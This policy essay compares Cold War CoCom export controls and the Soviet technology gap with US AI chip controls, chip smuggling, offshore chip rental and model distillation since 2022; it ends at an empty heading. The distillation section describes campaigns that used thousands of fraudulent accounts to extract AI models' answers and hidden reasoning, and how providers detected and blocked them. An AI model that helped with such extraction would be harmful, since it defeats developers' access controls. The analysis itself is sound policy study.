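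The October police report found that 112 of the 141 controllers Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974 broke CoCom's rules. Of these, 32 were sold before 1976, when the rules were so unclear that the police did not blame the company. Another 55 could control three axes, and Norway could have licensed them if Kongsberg had asked. Wicken counts 17 controllers that clearly gave the Soviets more than the rules allowed: three in a large order for a factory at Volgodonsk, ten for French machines and four for Toshiba machines.

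Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in front of the cameras and proposed banning Toshiba's exports to the United States for up to five years, which would have cost the company $2.8 billion a year. The Reagan administration preferred to use the affair to get its allies to enforce export controls better. The Pentagon had already stopped making new contracts with Toshiba and Kongsberg, and Kongsberg had lost its automatic licence to buy American high technology. A 1988 trade act banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, but barred the two parent companies only from US government contracts. By then Kongsberg had been broken up, more because of heavy losses than the scandal.

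The affair also changed American policy. Early in 1987 the House of Representatives had passed amendments that would have lifted controls on about 40 percent of controlled goods. Perle told Congress that the amendments would lead to "dozens of Toshibas". According to Multinational Monitor (1987), the disclosure slowed the campaign for looser controls, which a National Academy of Sciences report had strengthened earlier that year.

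### How the French sales encouraged the others

In the mid-1970s the Soviets asked Toshiba Machine for advanced milling machines, and it refused, as the rules required. According to the law firm's investigation, Toshiba Machine's managers then saw the order apparently go to Ratier-Forest. When the Soviets returned in 1979, the managers believed that refusing again would lose the company a sale without stopping the Soviets from getting the machines.

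This account excuses Toshiba Machine and comes from an inquiry its parent company paid for, but the Norwegian police found independent evidence of the French sales in Kongsberg's records. The French government had not submitted the sales to CoCom, and in 1976 it told the other members that it disagreed with the American and British view that the embargo covered the whole package. The rules then mentioned numerical controllers but not the newer computerised kind. Toshiba's managers may therefore have seen the sales as a breach when France considered them legal, though the effect on a competitor that had obeyed the stricter reading was the same either way.

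An embargo on a product with several makers depends on the least reliable of them. If five companies can supply a machine and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is only 33 percent. A company that suspects another will sell has less reason to refuse, which lowers the chance further. Wrubel describes a similar case from 1976, when an American company, Cyril Bath, wanted to sell the Soviets ten metal-forming presses. Washington first refused a licence, then changed its mind because a French company was supplying comparable presses. CoCom still blocked the American sale, since France would not admit to having supplied any.

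Kongsberg had supplied five-axis controllers to Soviet shipyards through a French partner and learned that nobody punished it for doing so. But after CoCom clarified the rules in 1976, it designed a restricted controller for Eastern customers and, apart from the Volgodonsk order, kept broadly within the limits for several years. It went back to selling forbidden models in 1980–81, when its data division was close to collapse. Clear rules had some effect on the company, but not enough once it needed the orders to survive.

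*The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023) reports that the investigation found Kongsberg had also been working with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain on sales to the Soviets since the early 1970s. Those governments then opened their own inquiries and found more offences.

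## Estimates of the overall effect on the Soviet technology gap

When the Toshiba sale became public in 1987, policymakers in Washington were already arguing about whether export controls as a whole did much good. Congress's advisers, the Pentagon and the National Academies had all studied the question in the previous eight years. They agreed that the Soviet Union trailed the West in most technologies, but they had little evidence of how much of the lag CoCom had caused.

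### The 1979 study for Congress

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) examined the whole of East–West trade for two congressional committees, with help from the CIA, the Pentagon and outside specialists. OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) warned that many of the costs and benefits might be impossible to quantify. In a passage that Merton quotes, it reported that most observers thought Western technology had helped the Soviet armed forces, but that there was "no agreement on the degree or significance" of the help.

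OTA described a middle position between supporters of freer trade and those who wanted to deny the Soviets as much as possible. On this view, a communist country could eventually get anything it wanted badly enough, so the controls succeeded if they delayed the purchase or made it more difficult and expensive. This aim is realistic, but almost any embargo would achieve it to some degree. The controls were worth having only if the delay was long enough to affect what the Soviet military could do.

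OTA was more definite about what limited trade. The main obstacle was that communist countries could not sell enough in the West to pay for imports. Export controls had a significant effect only in a few industries that the buyers prioritized, such as computers and oil-extraction equipment. All the Soviet orders for American turnkey plants came during the brief period when the US Export-Import Bank could lend to the Soviet Union. Some later business went to American companies' subsidiaries in countries that offered better credit. A shortage of money, which lifting the embargo would not have removed, is therefore a third possible reason for the technology gap, besides Western denial and poor absorption.

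### The Pentagon's price for 79 refusals

In 1985 the Pentagon published *Assessing the Effect of Technology Transfer on U.S./Western Security*. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of the 1987 panel's report, called it the only major attempt until then to quantify the benefits of controls.

The study looked mainly at applications to export directly to the Soviet bloc that the US government had rejected in 1983 and 1984. From some 2,000 applications, military and technical experts picked 79 that involved militarily important, state-of-the-art technology with high potential for reverse engineering. They estimated that if Washington had approved all 79 and Soviet industry had exploited the technology, the Soviets would have saved $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years, or about $84 million to $168 million per application. The United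 States and its NATO allies would have had to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion over the same period to counter the improved Soviet weapons.

The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* gave the yearly Soviet saving alongside the Western cost, without saying that the cost covered 13 years. Readers could easily have concluded that each dollar the Soviets saved cost the West almost $15. Over equal periods, the figure would have been about $1.10.

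The 1987 panel mainly objected that the Pentagon had treated every refusal as a successful denial, without checking whether the Soviets could get the technology elsewhere or whether they could use it. Suppose the Soviets obtained half of the refused items by other means, which was their success rate for the VPK's requirements in 1976–80, and could have used only half of the rest. The refusals would then have cost them a quarter of the Pentagon's figure, or $1.7 billion to $3.3 billion.

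The estimate could also be too low for the whole embargo, because it left out sales that companies never proposed. The panel could not check the experts' judgements because it asked the Pentagon for the supporting data and did not receive them. It also found no support in the study's text for a more widely quoted claim, that the Soviet acquisition programme cost perhaps $20 billion to $50 billion a year. That range is at least 20 times the annual saving from the 79 cases.

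The study's most useful finding may be that the experts considered only 79 of the applications, or 4 percent, important enough to price, so most of the benefit probably came from a small part of the control list. The panel drew much the same conclusion.

### The 1987 panel's verdict

Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, led the panel. It reviewed intelligence evidence, obtained unusual access to the Commerce Department's licence files, surveyed American companies and interviewed officials in Europe and Asia. It decided that a strictly numerical comparison of costs and benefits was not feasible. It judged that controls made acquiring Western technology slower and more expensive but "rarely" stopped a buyer as determined as the Soviet Union. It did not know how much these delays had held back the deployment of advanced Soviet weapons.

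The panel did not think the gap of 5 to 10 years in most dual-use technologies was closing, and it doubted that an influx of Western technology would close it substantially if the West kept innovating quickly. This is a weaker claim than that controls made no difference. A newspaper account of a preliminary draft reported that the controls had "not significantly improved" American security, but the published report, the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, called them an appropriate policy when Western governments developed and applied them together. It also said that American efforts since the late 1970s to make them more effective had been necessary.

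Richard Perle dismissed the panel as "largely interested parties", because its members included executives from Hewlett-Packard and General Electric. The objection has some merit, since both companies would have gained from looser rules. But the panel also included a former defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Bobby Ray Inman, who as deputy director of the CIA had released the 1982 report that alarmed Washington about Soviet acquisitions. Perle had an interest too, because the panel was criticising his policy. His deputy Stephen Bryen called the controls "a very effective program", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987).

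The panel had better evidence on enforcement than on the gap. Officials examined so many harmless exports that they had little time for dangerous ones. An American customs officer abroad complained, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs." Ninety percent of licence applications concerned non-communist countries. Two-thirds were for items of so little military importance that any CoCom member could ship them to China without asking the committee. Licences for sensitive products bound for non-communist countries took no longer to process than other licences, which suggests officials gave them no extra attention.

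American re-export rules also weakened cooperation. Most CoCom governments thought the rules infringed their sovereignty and refused to help enforce them. Independent foreign companies filed only about 10 percent of re-export applications, and the panel concluded that most others either did not know the rules or paid little attention to them. Some European companies were switching to suppliers outside the United States, partly to avoid the delays. This reduced the share of trade that American officials could inspect, though CoCom countries still applied their own controls to products made there.

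### What changed by 1991

A second National Academies panel concluded in *Finding Common Ground* (1991) that the Soviet Union was still "at least 5 to 10 years behind" in most key technologies. The panel also found no overall change in Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology during the late 1980s.

It also reproduced the Pentagon's ratings of 20 militarily related technologies.

| Standing | 1986 | 1990 |
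|---|---|---|
| United States ahead | 13 | 15 |
| Equal | 7: aerodynamics, conventional warheads, nuclear warheads, lasers, electro-optical sensors, optics, mobile power sources | 3: lasers, electro-optical sensors, optics |
| Soviet Union ahead | None | 2: conventional warheads, armour materials |

The change from 13 to 15 is better evidence that the American lead persisted than that it grew, because the Pentagon changed the categories. The two American gains were in aerodynamics and power sources, but the power category covered mobile power and energy storage in 1986, and by 1990 it covered pulse power, which delivers energy in short bursts. The Pentagon also dropped nuclear warheads and split materials into two fields.

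### Bornstein, Noren and Hanson

Three specialists on the Soviet economy and its technology reached different conclusions, partly because they were judging different things. Morris Bornstein, who sat on OTA's advisory panel, assessed the whole Soviet economy. He concluded that Western technology raised productivity only modestly, which suggests that losing some of it would have done the economy little harm. But economy-wide productivity is a poor guide to military effects, since a machine can be important to a missile factory without noticeably affecting national output.

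James Noren, a CIA economist, wrote in 2001 that the agency had been "consistently bearish" about the effectiveness of export controls. Merton draws two reasons from Noren's account: the United States often failed to get other suppliers to join in, and the Soviets usually found substitutes within their own bloc. The CIA was also publishing alarming reports about Soviet acquisitions, but these were compatible with its doubts about controls, because successful smuggling is a sign of a leaky embargo. Noren's account is good evidence of what CIA economists believed, but he admitted that the agency had struggled to measure the effects of illicit transfers, so their belief did not rest on a firm measurement. A 1986 CIA report said controls were only "possibly" a cause of the Soviet lag in semiconductors.

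Philip Hanson was more favourable to the embargo. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites his conclusion that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay progress. He also documented how badly Soviet chemical plants used imported equipment, so he did not regard denial and poor absorption as mutually exclusive explanations.

### Denial or poor absorption

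According to the denial explanation, the Soviet Union trailed because the West withheld machines, components and know-how. According to the absorption explanation, Soviet industry would have trailed anyway because it absorbed new technology badly. The two explanations differ on when and where the gap should have been widest.

*Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, a chapter of the OTA study, shows that the gap was already substantial before CoCom existed, which is evidence that denial was not its main cause. Russian governments had been importing foreign know-how to catch up since Peter the Great, and in 1912 Russian factories made only 55 percent by value of the machinery sold in the country. Between 1929 and 1932, Ford, General Electric and other Western companies helped design enormous Soviet plants, which accounted for the output growth of most industries until 1941. After the war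 the Soviets needed foreign technology again, first from dismantled German factories and then from Western suppliers. Open access to Western technology had raised output quickly without enabling Soviet industry to keep up by itself, although the German invasion left it little time to learn.

Soviet incentives help to explain the technology gap. Planners rewarded managers mainly for increasing physical output within the plan period. A manager who stopped a production line to install a new process could miss the target, and later gains in quality or efficiency earned him little. In 1965 Premier Alexei Kosygin tried to replace gross output with sales as the main measure of success and to give profits a larger role. If the reform had lasted and innovation had sped up under an unchanged embargo, that would have pointed to incentives as the cause. But from 1971 the government returned to central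 administrative methods.

Changes in the embargo offer some support for the denial explanation. Between 1959 and 1963, soon after CoCom shortened its list, the Soviets bought at least 50 complete chemical plants. This may show that earlier controls had held them back, although the OTA chapter gives another reason, which is that they were turning to industries for which they had taken little from Germany. In the 1970s, when enforcement was weak, the CIA found that the Soviets were catching up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits.

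The effect of tightening the controls in the 1980s is harder to interpret. The gap persisted, as supporters of the controls would have predicted, but the 1991 panel thought that disruption from Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had made it even harder for Soviet industry to apply foreign technology. Either the controls or this difficulty could therefore explain the lag in those years.

No one has measured the lag in the same way for restricted and unrestricted goods, but the Pentagon's ratings allow a rough comparison between sectors. In 1986 the Soviets were level with the United States in conventional and nuclear warheads, which were among the goods the West was least willing to sell, so denial alone did not determine where they fell behind. Spies may have helped them keep up in warheads, but so did decades of generous funding. The Soviets also made poor use of photocopiers and chemical plants,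 which they could buy legally. Supercomputers are the best evidence that denial held them back, because Soviet industry could not replace the Western machines.

### Why the military did better

The embargo was aimed mainly at the Soviet armed forces, yet their deployed equipment was often as modern as the West's. The 1987 National Academies panel attributed this to the priority given to the military. Defence projects had first claim on equipment and could draw on civilian scientists, perhaps more than half of whom did some military work. Some scientists took temporary military jobs simply to use better equipment for their own research. Unlike civilian customers, the military could also force factories to adopt new methods.

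The Soviet Union did much better where it suspended its usual rules, which is good evidence that its organisation mattered. It is weaker evidence that the embargo failed, because espionage served the military first, so the embargo hurt defence industries less than civilian ones. Western armed forces also often used older technology than civilian companies did, so the Soviets could match a Western weapon in service while remaining years behind the best Western chips.

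Because the military made better use of Western technology, controls could also have mattered more for weapons than for the economy. Suppose civilian factories could make good use of 20 percent of the Western machines they received, and arms factories 60 percent. If lifting controls let each group get all 100 of the machines it wanted instead of 50, the civilian factories would gain 10 useful machines and the arms factories 30. These percentages are invented, but with a difference of this kind, Bornstein and Hanson could both be right, Bornstein about modest gains in productivity and Hanson about a delay in military progress. Poor absorption was probably the main reason for the general lag, and denial probably lengthened it most for military users who could have exploited what the West withheld.

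### What Soviet lobbying proves

Merton suggests that the strongest indirect evidence for the controls may be how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against them, since a government would hardly have bothered if they had done it no harm. But lobbying is cheap compared with building a chip factory, and Moscow could benefit from a quarrel between Washington and its allies even if it got no more machines. The Soviets also wanted normal tariff treatment from the United States, though OTA judged that the effect of its absence on American imports from the East had so far been more symbolic than practical.

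The prices the Soviets paid are better evidence, because they paid in scarce foreign currency. Intelligence agencies estimated that illegally acquired dual-use technology cost them at least twice the market price. This premium does not measure what the Soviets lost by going without items they could not get at any price, which may have been the larger loss.

### Whether copying kept the Soviet Union behind

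The 1987 panel suspected that dependence on outdated Western technology had preserved or widened the lag. A country that copies has to wait for each original, and its engineers get less practice at creating new designs. East German espionage did reduce patenting, but it also narrowed the productivity gap, so the benefit of the stolen information apparently outweighed the lost research, at least for a time.

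Ministries had the most reason to copy where they were already behind, so copying and backwardness would have occurred together even if every copy helped. Their association therefore does not show that copying widened the gap. Soviet design would not necessarily have thrived without copying, either. Managers who avoided imported processes for fear of missing their targets had the same reason to avoid domestic inventions, and OTA's specialists expected major innovations to come more often from the West than from Soviet research.

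Copying probably discouraged some good Soviet work, particularly in computing, but for most factories it was a slow way of catching up in a system that offered few faster ones. The argument that access to Western designs kept the Soviet Union behind is also awkward for supporters of the embargo. It implies that withholding the designs helped the Soviet Union and that the West should have sold it as many old computers as it would buy, which few people on either side believed.

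## Chip controls, smuggling and distillation since 2022

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months to sell AI chips to China, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out could help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. In 2026 the US government opened a route for selling previously refused chips to China, then restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in other countries.

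### The controls from 2022 to 2025

AI developers train and run their models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted exports to China of the most advanced GPUs, computers containing them and the equipment for making them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the rule a year later.

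The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power for leading AI models, for both civilian and military purposes. CoCom's members, by contrast, justified their controls by military uses.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
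| October 2023 | Controls extended to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China, and tightened against shipment through third countries |
| December 2024 | Changes to the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, including some goods made abroad |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: a worldwide licensing system in tiers, with controls on some models' weights |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
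| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider sales of the H200 and weaker chips to China case by case |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale remote access and for shipments to five more countries; AI Diffusion Rule formally withdrawn |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The controls on goods made abroad matter because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. The United States claims authority over such chips when their makers use American technology, and keeps that authority when another company builds them into a foreign server.

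### The H200 and the H20

President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is the strongest chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came before its current Blackwell chips. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had applied a presumption of denial, meaning applicants should expect a refusal. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below two limits.

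One limit is on memory speed, at 6,500 gigabytes per second. The other requires a chip's total processing performance (TPP) to be less than 21,000. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. The H200 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

The exporter must also certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half the shipments to American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each batch. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Financial Express reports that the chips also incur a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China.

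The easing applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company could apply to receive H200s in Shanghai, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to the same company's data centre in Malaysia. It did not relax the controls on chipmaking equipment either.

The H20 is a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rules. It falls below both limits, but case-by-case review is open only to chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The cap is also an obstacle, because it limits exports to half of American sales, which are very small for the H20. The January policy therefore suits the H200 much better than a chip made for the Chinese market.

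Few H200s seem to have entered China by this route. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed his staff to work faster. But Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

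Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If that sum had paid for all the chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price, so Nvidia must have sold most of them earlier or not yet counted them as sales. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Both governments and Nvidia have now held back the H200, so American controls alone do not explain why Chinese developers lack it.

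### Smuggled servers

The largest smuggling case with a guilty plea concerns servers from an American manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but in March 2026 they accused three men connected with it of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China in a scheme that began around October 2023. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom the indictment calls a "fixer", pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to smuggle and obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has not pleaded guilty, nor has Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office who is a fugitive.

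The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* summarises the scheme as prosecutors describe it. A company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for itself, and the smugglers repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The servers were already there when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect them, so Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummies. Surveillance cameras filmed them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

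Estimates of the total are much less certain. The research firm SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they need, reached China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which reported the claim, relied on the firm as its only source. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to one million chips. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy 50,000 to 67,000 chips, assuming an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $400,000. On these assumptions, the best-documented case accounts for 5 to 9 percent of the estimated total. Either investigators have found only a small part of the trade, or SemiAnalysis has overestimated it.

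CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and that some later leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). This does not prove smuggling, because leasing computing power to foreign customers could be legal.

### Renting chips abroad

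Until November 2026 a Chinese company could use restricted chips without smuggling them. BIS required a licence to sell the chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. But the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) that such a company could rent time on chips in someone else's data centre outside China, including in Southeast Asia. The data centre owned the chips, and the Chinese company used them over the internet.

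Demand from Chinese companies led to a data-centre building boom in Southeast Asia, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, but where a company records a sale does not show where the chips went. Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, leased Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. The Justice Department is investigating whether it broke the export rules, and Megaspeed says it complies with them. In late November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to ship it controlled goods.

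The rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies headquartered in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) puts this at roughly the capacity of 750 H100s or H200s. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. A data centre that already rented out more than the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop.

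The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* describes the rule's other main changes. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the user belongs to an American company. BIS also made it harder for chip designers from China to have advanced processors made in foreign factories, another possible way around the controls.

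The rule allows computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shopping and video sites. BIS will judge other applications case by case, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not explained what it will consider. A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia had reportedly suspended orders from data centres in all five countries except Brazil. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business, and suggested that Chinese developers might train their models at home and use foreign data centres to serve customers.

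### How distillation works

A developer with too few chips can save some work through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records, which found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industry. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian report on the same review, describes a 2024 experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that shows how distillation is done.

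1. The researchers began with a student that could already read and write, Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba with 72 billion weights.
2. They obtained answers from o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering it, and selected about 5,000 of them.
3. They used a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to translate and process the answers. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages.
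4. They trained Qwen on the examples.

In the last step, a computer gives the student model a question and the beginning of the teacher model's answer, then checks the probability p that the student assigns to the teacher's next token (a word or part of a word). The error for that token is −ln(p), which is 1.61 when p is 20 percent and 0.69 when p is 50 percent. The computer slightly adjusts the student's weights to reduce the error, then moves on to the next token. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions of the same kind the way the teacher does.

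An outsider can distill a teacher model without its weights. A company distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible token, which contain more information than the finished text. Outsiders usually see only the text, and many companies now hide the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. That reasoning is especially valuable for training because it shows how to reach an answer.

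Distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. It objects to competitors distilling those models without permission. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its models' answers to build competing products, and Anthropic has similar restrictions for its Claude models.

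### What distillation saves and what still needs chips

Distillation mainly saves a developer the work of finding out what good answers look like. The teacher model's developer has paid for experts, experiments and failed training runs, while the student model's developer pays only for the answers and can train on them as often as it likes. Anthropic says a competitor can acquire powerful capabilities this way with a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them independently. The Reuters review is more cautious, concluding that distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper models but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power.

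The table gives a rough estimate of where that power goes for a model with 72 billion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and producing text takes about two. The quantities of text are assumptions, except for the number of examples, which comes from the Shanghai experiment, and the number of exchanges, which is Anthropic's combined count for three Chinese developers.

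| Task | Tokens | Operations | Share of base training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base training on general text | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 100 percent |
| Training on 10,750 examples of 5,000 tokens | 54 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0003 percent |
| Training on 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens | 32 billion | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.2 percent |
| Reinforcement learning: one million problems, 64 attempts each, 10,000 tokens per attempt | 640 billion | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.7 percent |
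| Serving users for one day | 1 trillion | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.9 percent |

Training on a teacher's answers is therefore very cheap, but the student must first learn language and general knowledge in base training. A developer can skip base training by starting from a model whose weights someone else has published, as the Shanghai researchers did, but the student is then limited by that model's quality.

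Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of computing power. The model attempts problems many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Distilled examples can give the student model a better start, so fewer attempts fail, and a stronger model can do the scoring. But the student still has to produce its own attempts, because the aim is to improve its own problem-solving.

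Serving users takes computing for as long as the model is in use. In this example, answering users for 54 days takes as much computing as all of base training. Distillation reduces the computing needed to serve users only if it lets a developer use a smaller model for the same job.

By the same figures, 750 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could complete the base training in about 300 days. Serving a trillion tokens a day at that efficiency would take about 4,200 chips, and more in practice because chips usually run less efficiently when answering users. The new limit on renting would therefore not prevent a Chinese company from slowly training a medium-sized model abroad, but it would restrict a large service. The leading models need far more computing than this example.

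### Accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could reach within a few months. A single account might therefore look normal, so Anthropic would have to notice that many accounts were working together.

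By October Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese developers. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports the company's early evidence that new safeguards had cut the amount of data these campaigns collected by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign. But it can count only the campaigns it detects, so the actual reduction was smaller if some developers went undetected.

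OpenAI disclosed on 30 September that it had disrupted an attempt, begun in July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It found related activity from more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to people connected with Moonshot. The Information later reported, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Some sources said Anthropic's new defences had led the Chinese companies to turn to OpenAI. None of the three companies had confirmed this when IBTimes UK published its account.

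Blocking accounts also does not stop developers from buying other people's conversations with a model, a practice Jon Martindale (2026) points to in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. These developers can collect the model's answers without sending it any prompts.

### Replies and doubts

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Chinese officials told American officials in July that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. People in the Chinese industry also credit better algorithms and model designs for their progress, while the US government thinks using American models helped significantly to narrow the gap.

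Nobody outside the companies can check the accusations, because no independent party has published server logs, account records or training data that establish them. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse and benefit if the government restrains those companies. They are also the only ones who can see who used their models, so their counts of accounts and exchanges are the best available. It is harder for them to know whether a developer used the answers to train its own model, to test it, or hardly at all. Similar answers from two models do not prove that one was trained on the other's output, since both may have learned from the same public text, which now contains a great deal of writing by AI models.

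EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not quantify how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. The contribution cannot be inferred from the number of exchanges, because sixteen million is small compared with the text used in base training, but a few thousand well-chosen solutions can noticeably improve a model's mathematics or programming. The best test would be to train the same base model with and without the collected answers and compare the results, but only the accused developers could do this for their own models.

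Distillation probably helped Chinese developers most in the final stages of training, where good examples are scarce and expensive. It cannot explain how they built strong base models or ran them for many users. The Reuters review is good evidence that Chinese companies and universities use answers from American models, because it draws on their own papers and patents. But most of the documented experiments used older OpenAI models, such as GPT-4 and o1, so they do not show how far the newest Chinese models depend on the newest American ones.

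### Government measures in 2026

American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that if Chinese companies' covert distillation amounted to theft, sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". On 8 September the National Security Agency issued an advisory, and US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. China threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

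These steps were warnings and did not ban distillation, which is not illegal in itself. An accusation of theft has to rest on how a company got a model's answers, such as through fraudulent accounts, or on the terms it accepted when it signed up. The November chip rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, but that control would not have stopped distillation, which uses a model's answers and not its weights.

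A programme the Chinese government published in January supports distillation for industrial uses, without requiring companies to use American models as teachers. Smaller models suit factories because they cost less to run and need fewer advanced chips.

### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged leading models by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks. Such estimates generally measure the time between a leading model reaching a certain level and a follower matching it. These lags are much shorter than the years-long Soviet lags in computing, but AI models also improve much faster than chips did. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, a follower four months behind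 could do tasks half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind could do tasks about 30 percent as long.

The open-weight figure is only a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese developers keep their weights private, and companies elsewhere also publish theirs. Companies also wait different lengths of time between finishing training and releasing a model, and one that tests a model internally for months is further ahead than public comparisons suggest.

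A distilled model may also do better on tests than in ordinary work. Its developer can train it on another model's answers to the kinds of problems that appear in well-known tests, and it may then fail on tasks that neither the tests nor the training examples covered. Private tests reduce this problem, but they still cover only some tasks.

A gap in months doesn't measure how much a country can do with its models, because a model needs only one successful run to match a score. Serving millions of users or running thousands of copies on research at once takes many more chips. If two countries had equally good models but one had ten times as much computing power to run them, that country could produce ten times as much work, and the measured gap would still be zero. The chip controls could therefore have a large effect that these comparisons miss.

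## Whether the Soviet record applies to distillation

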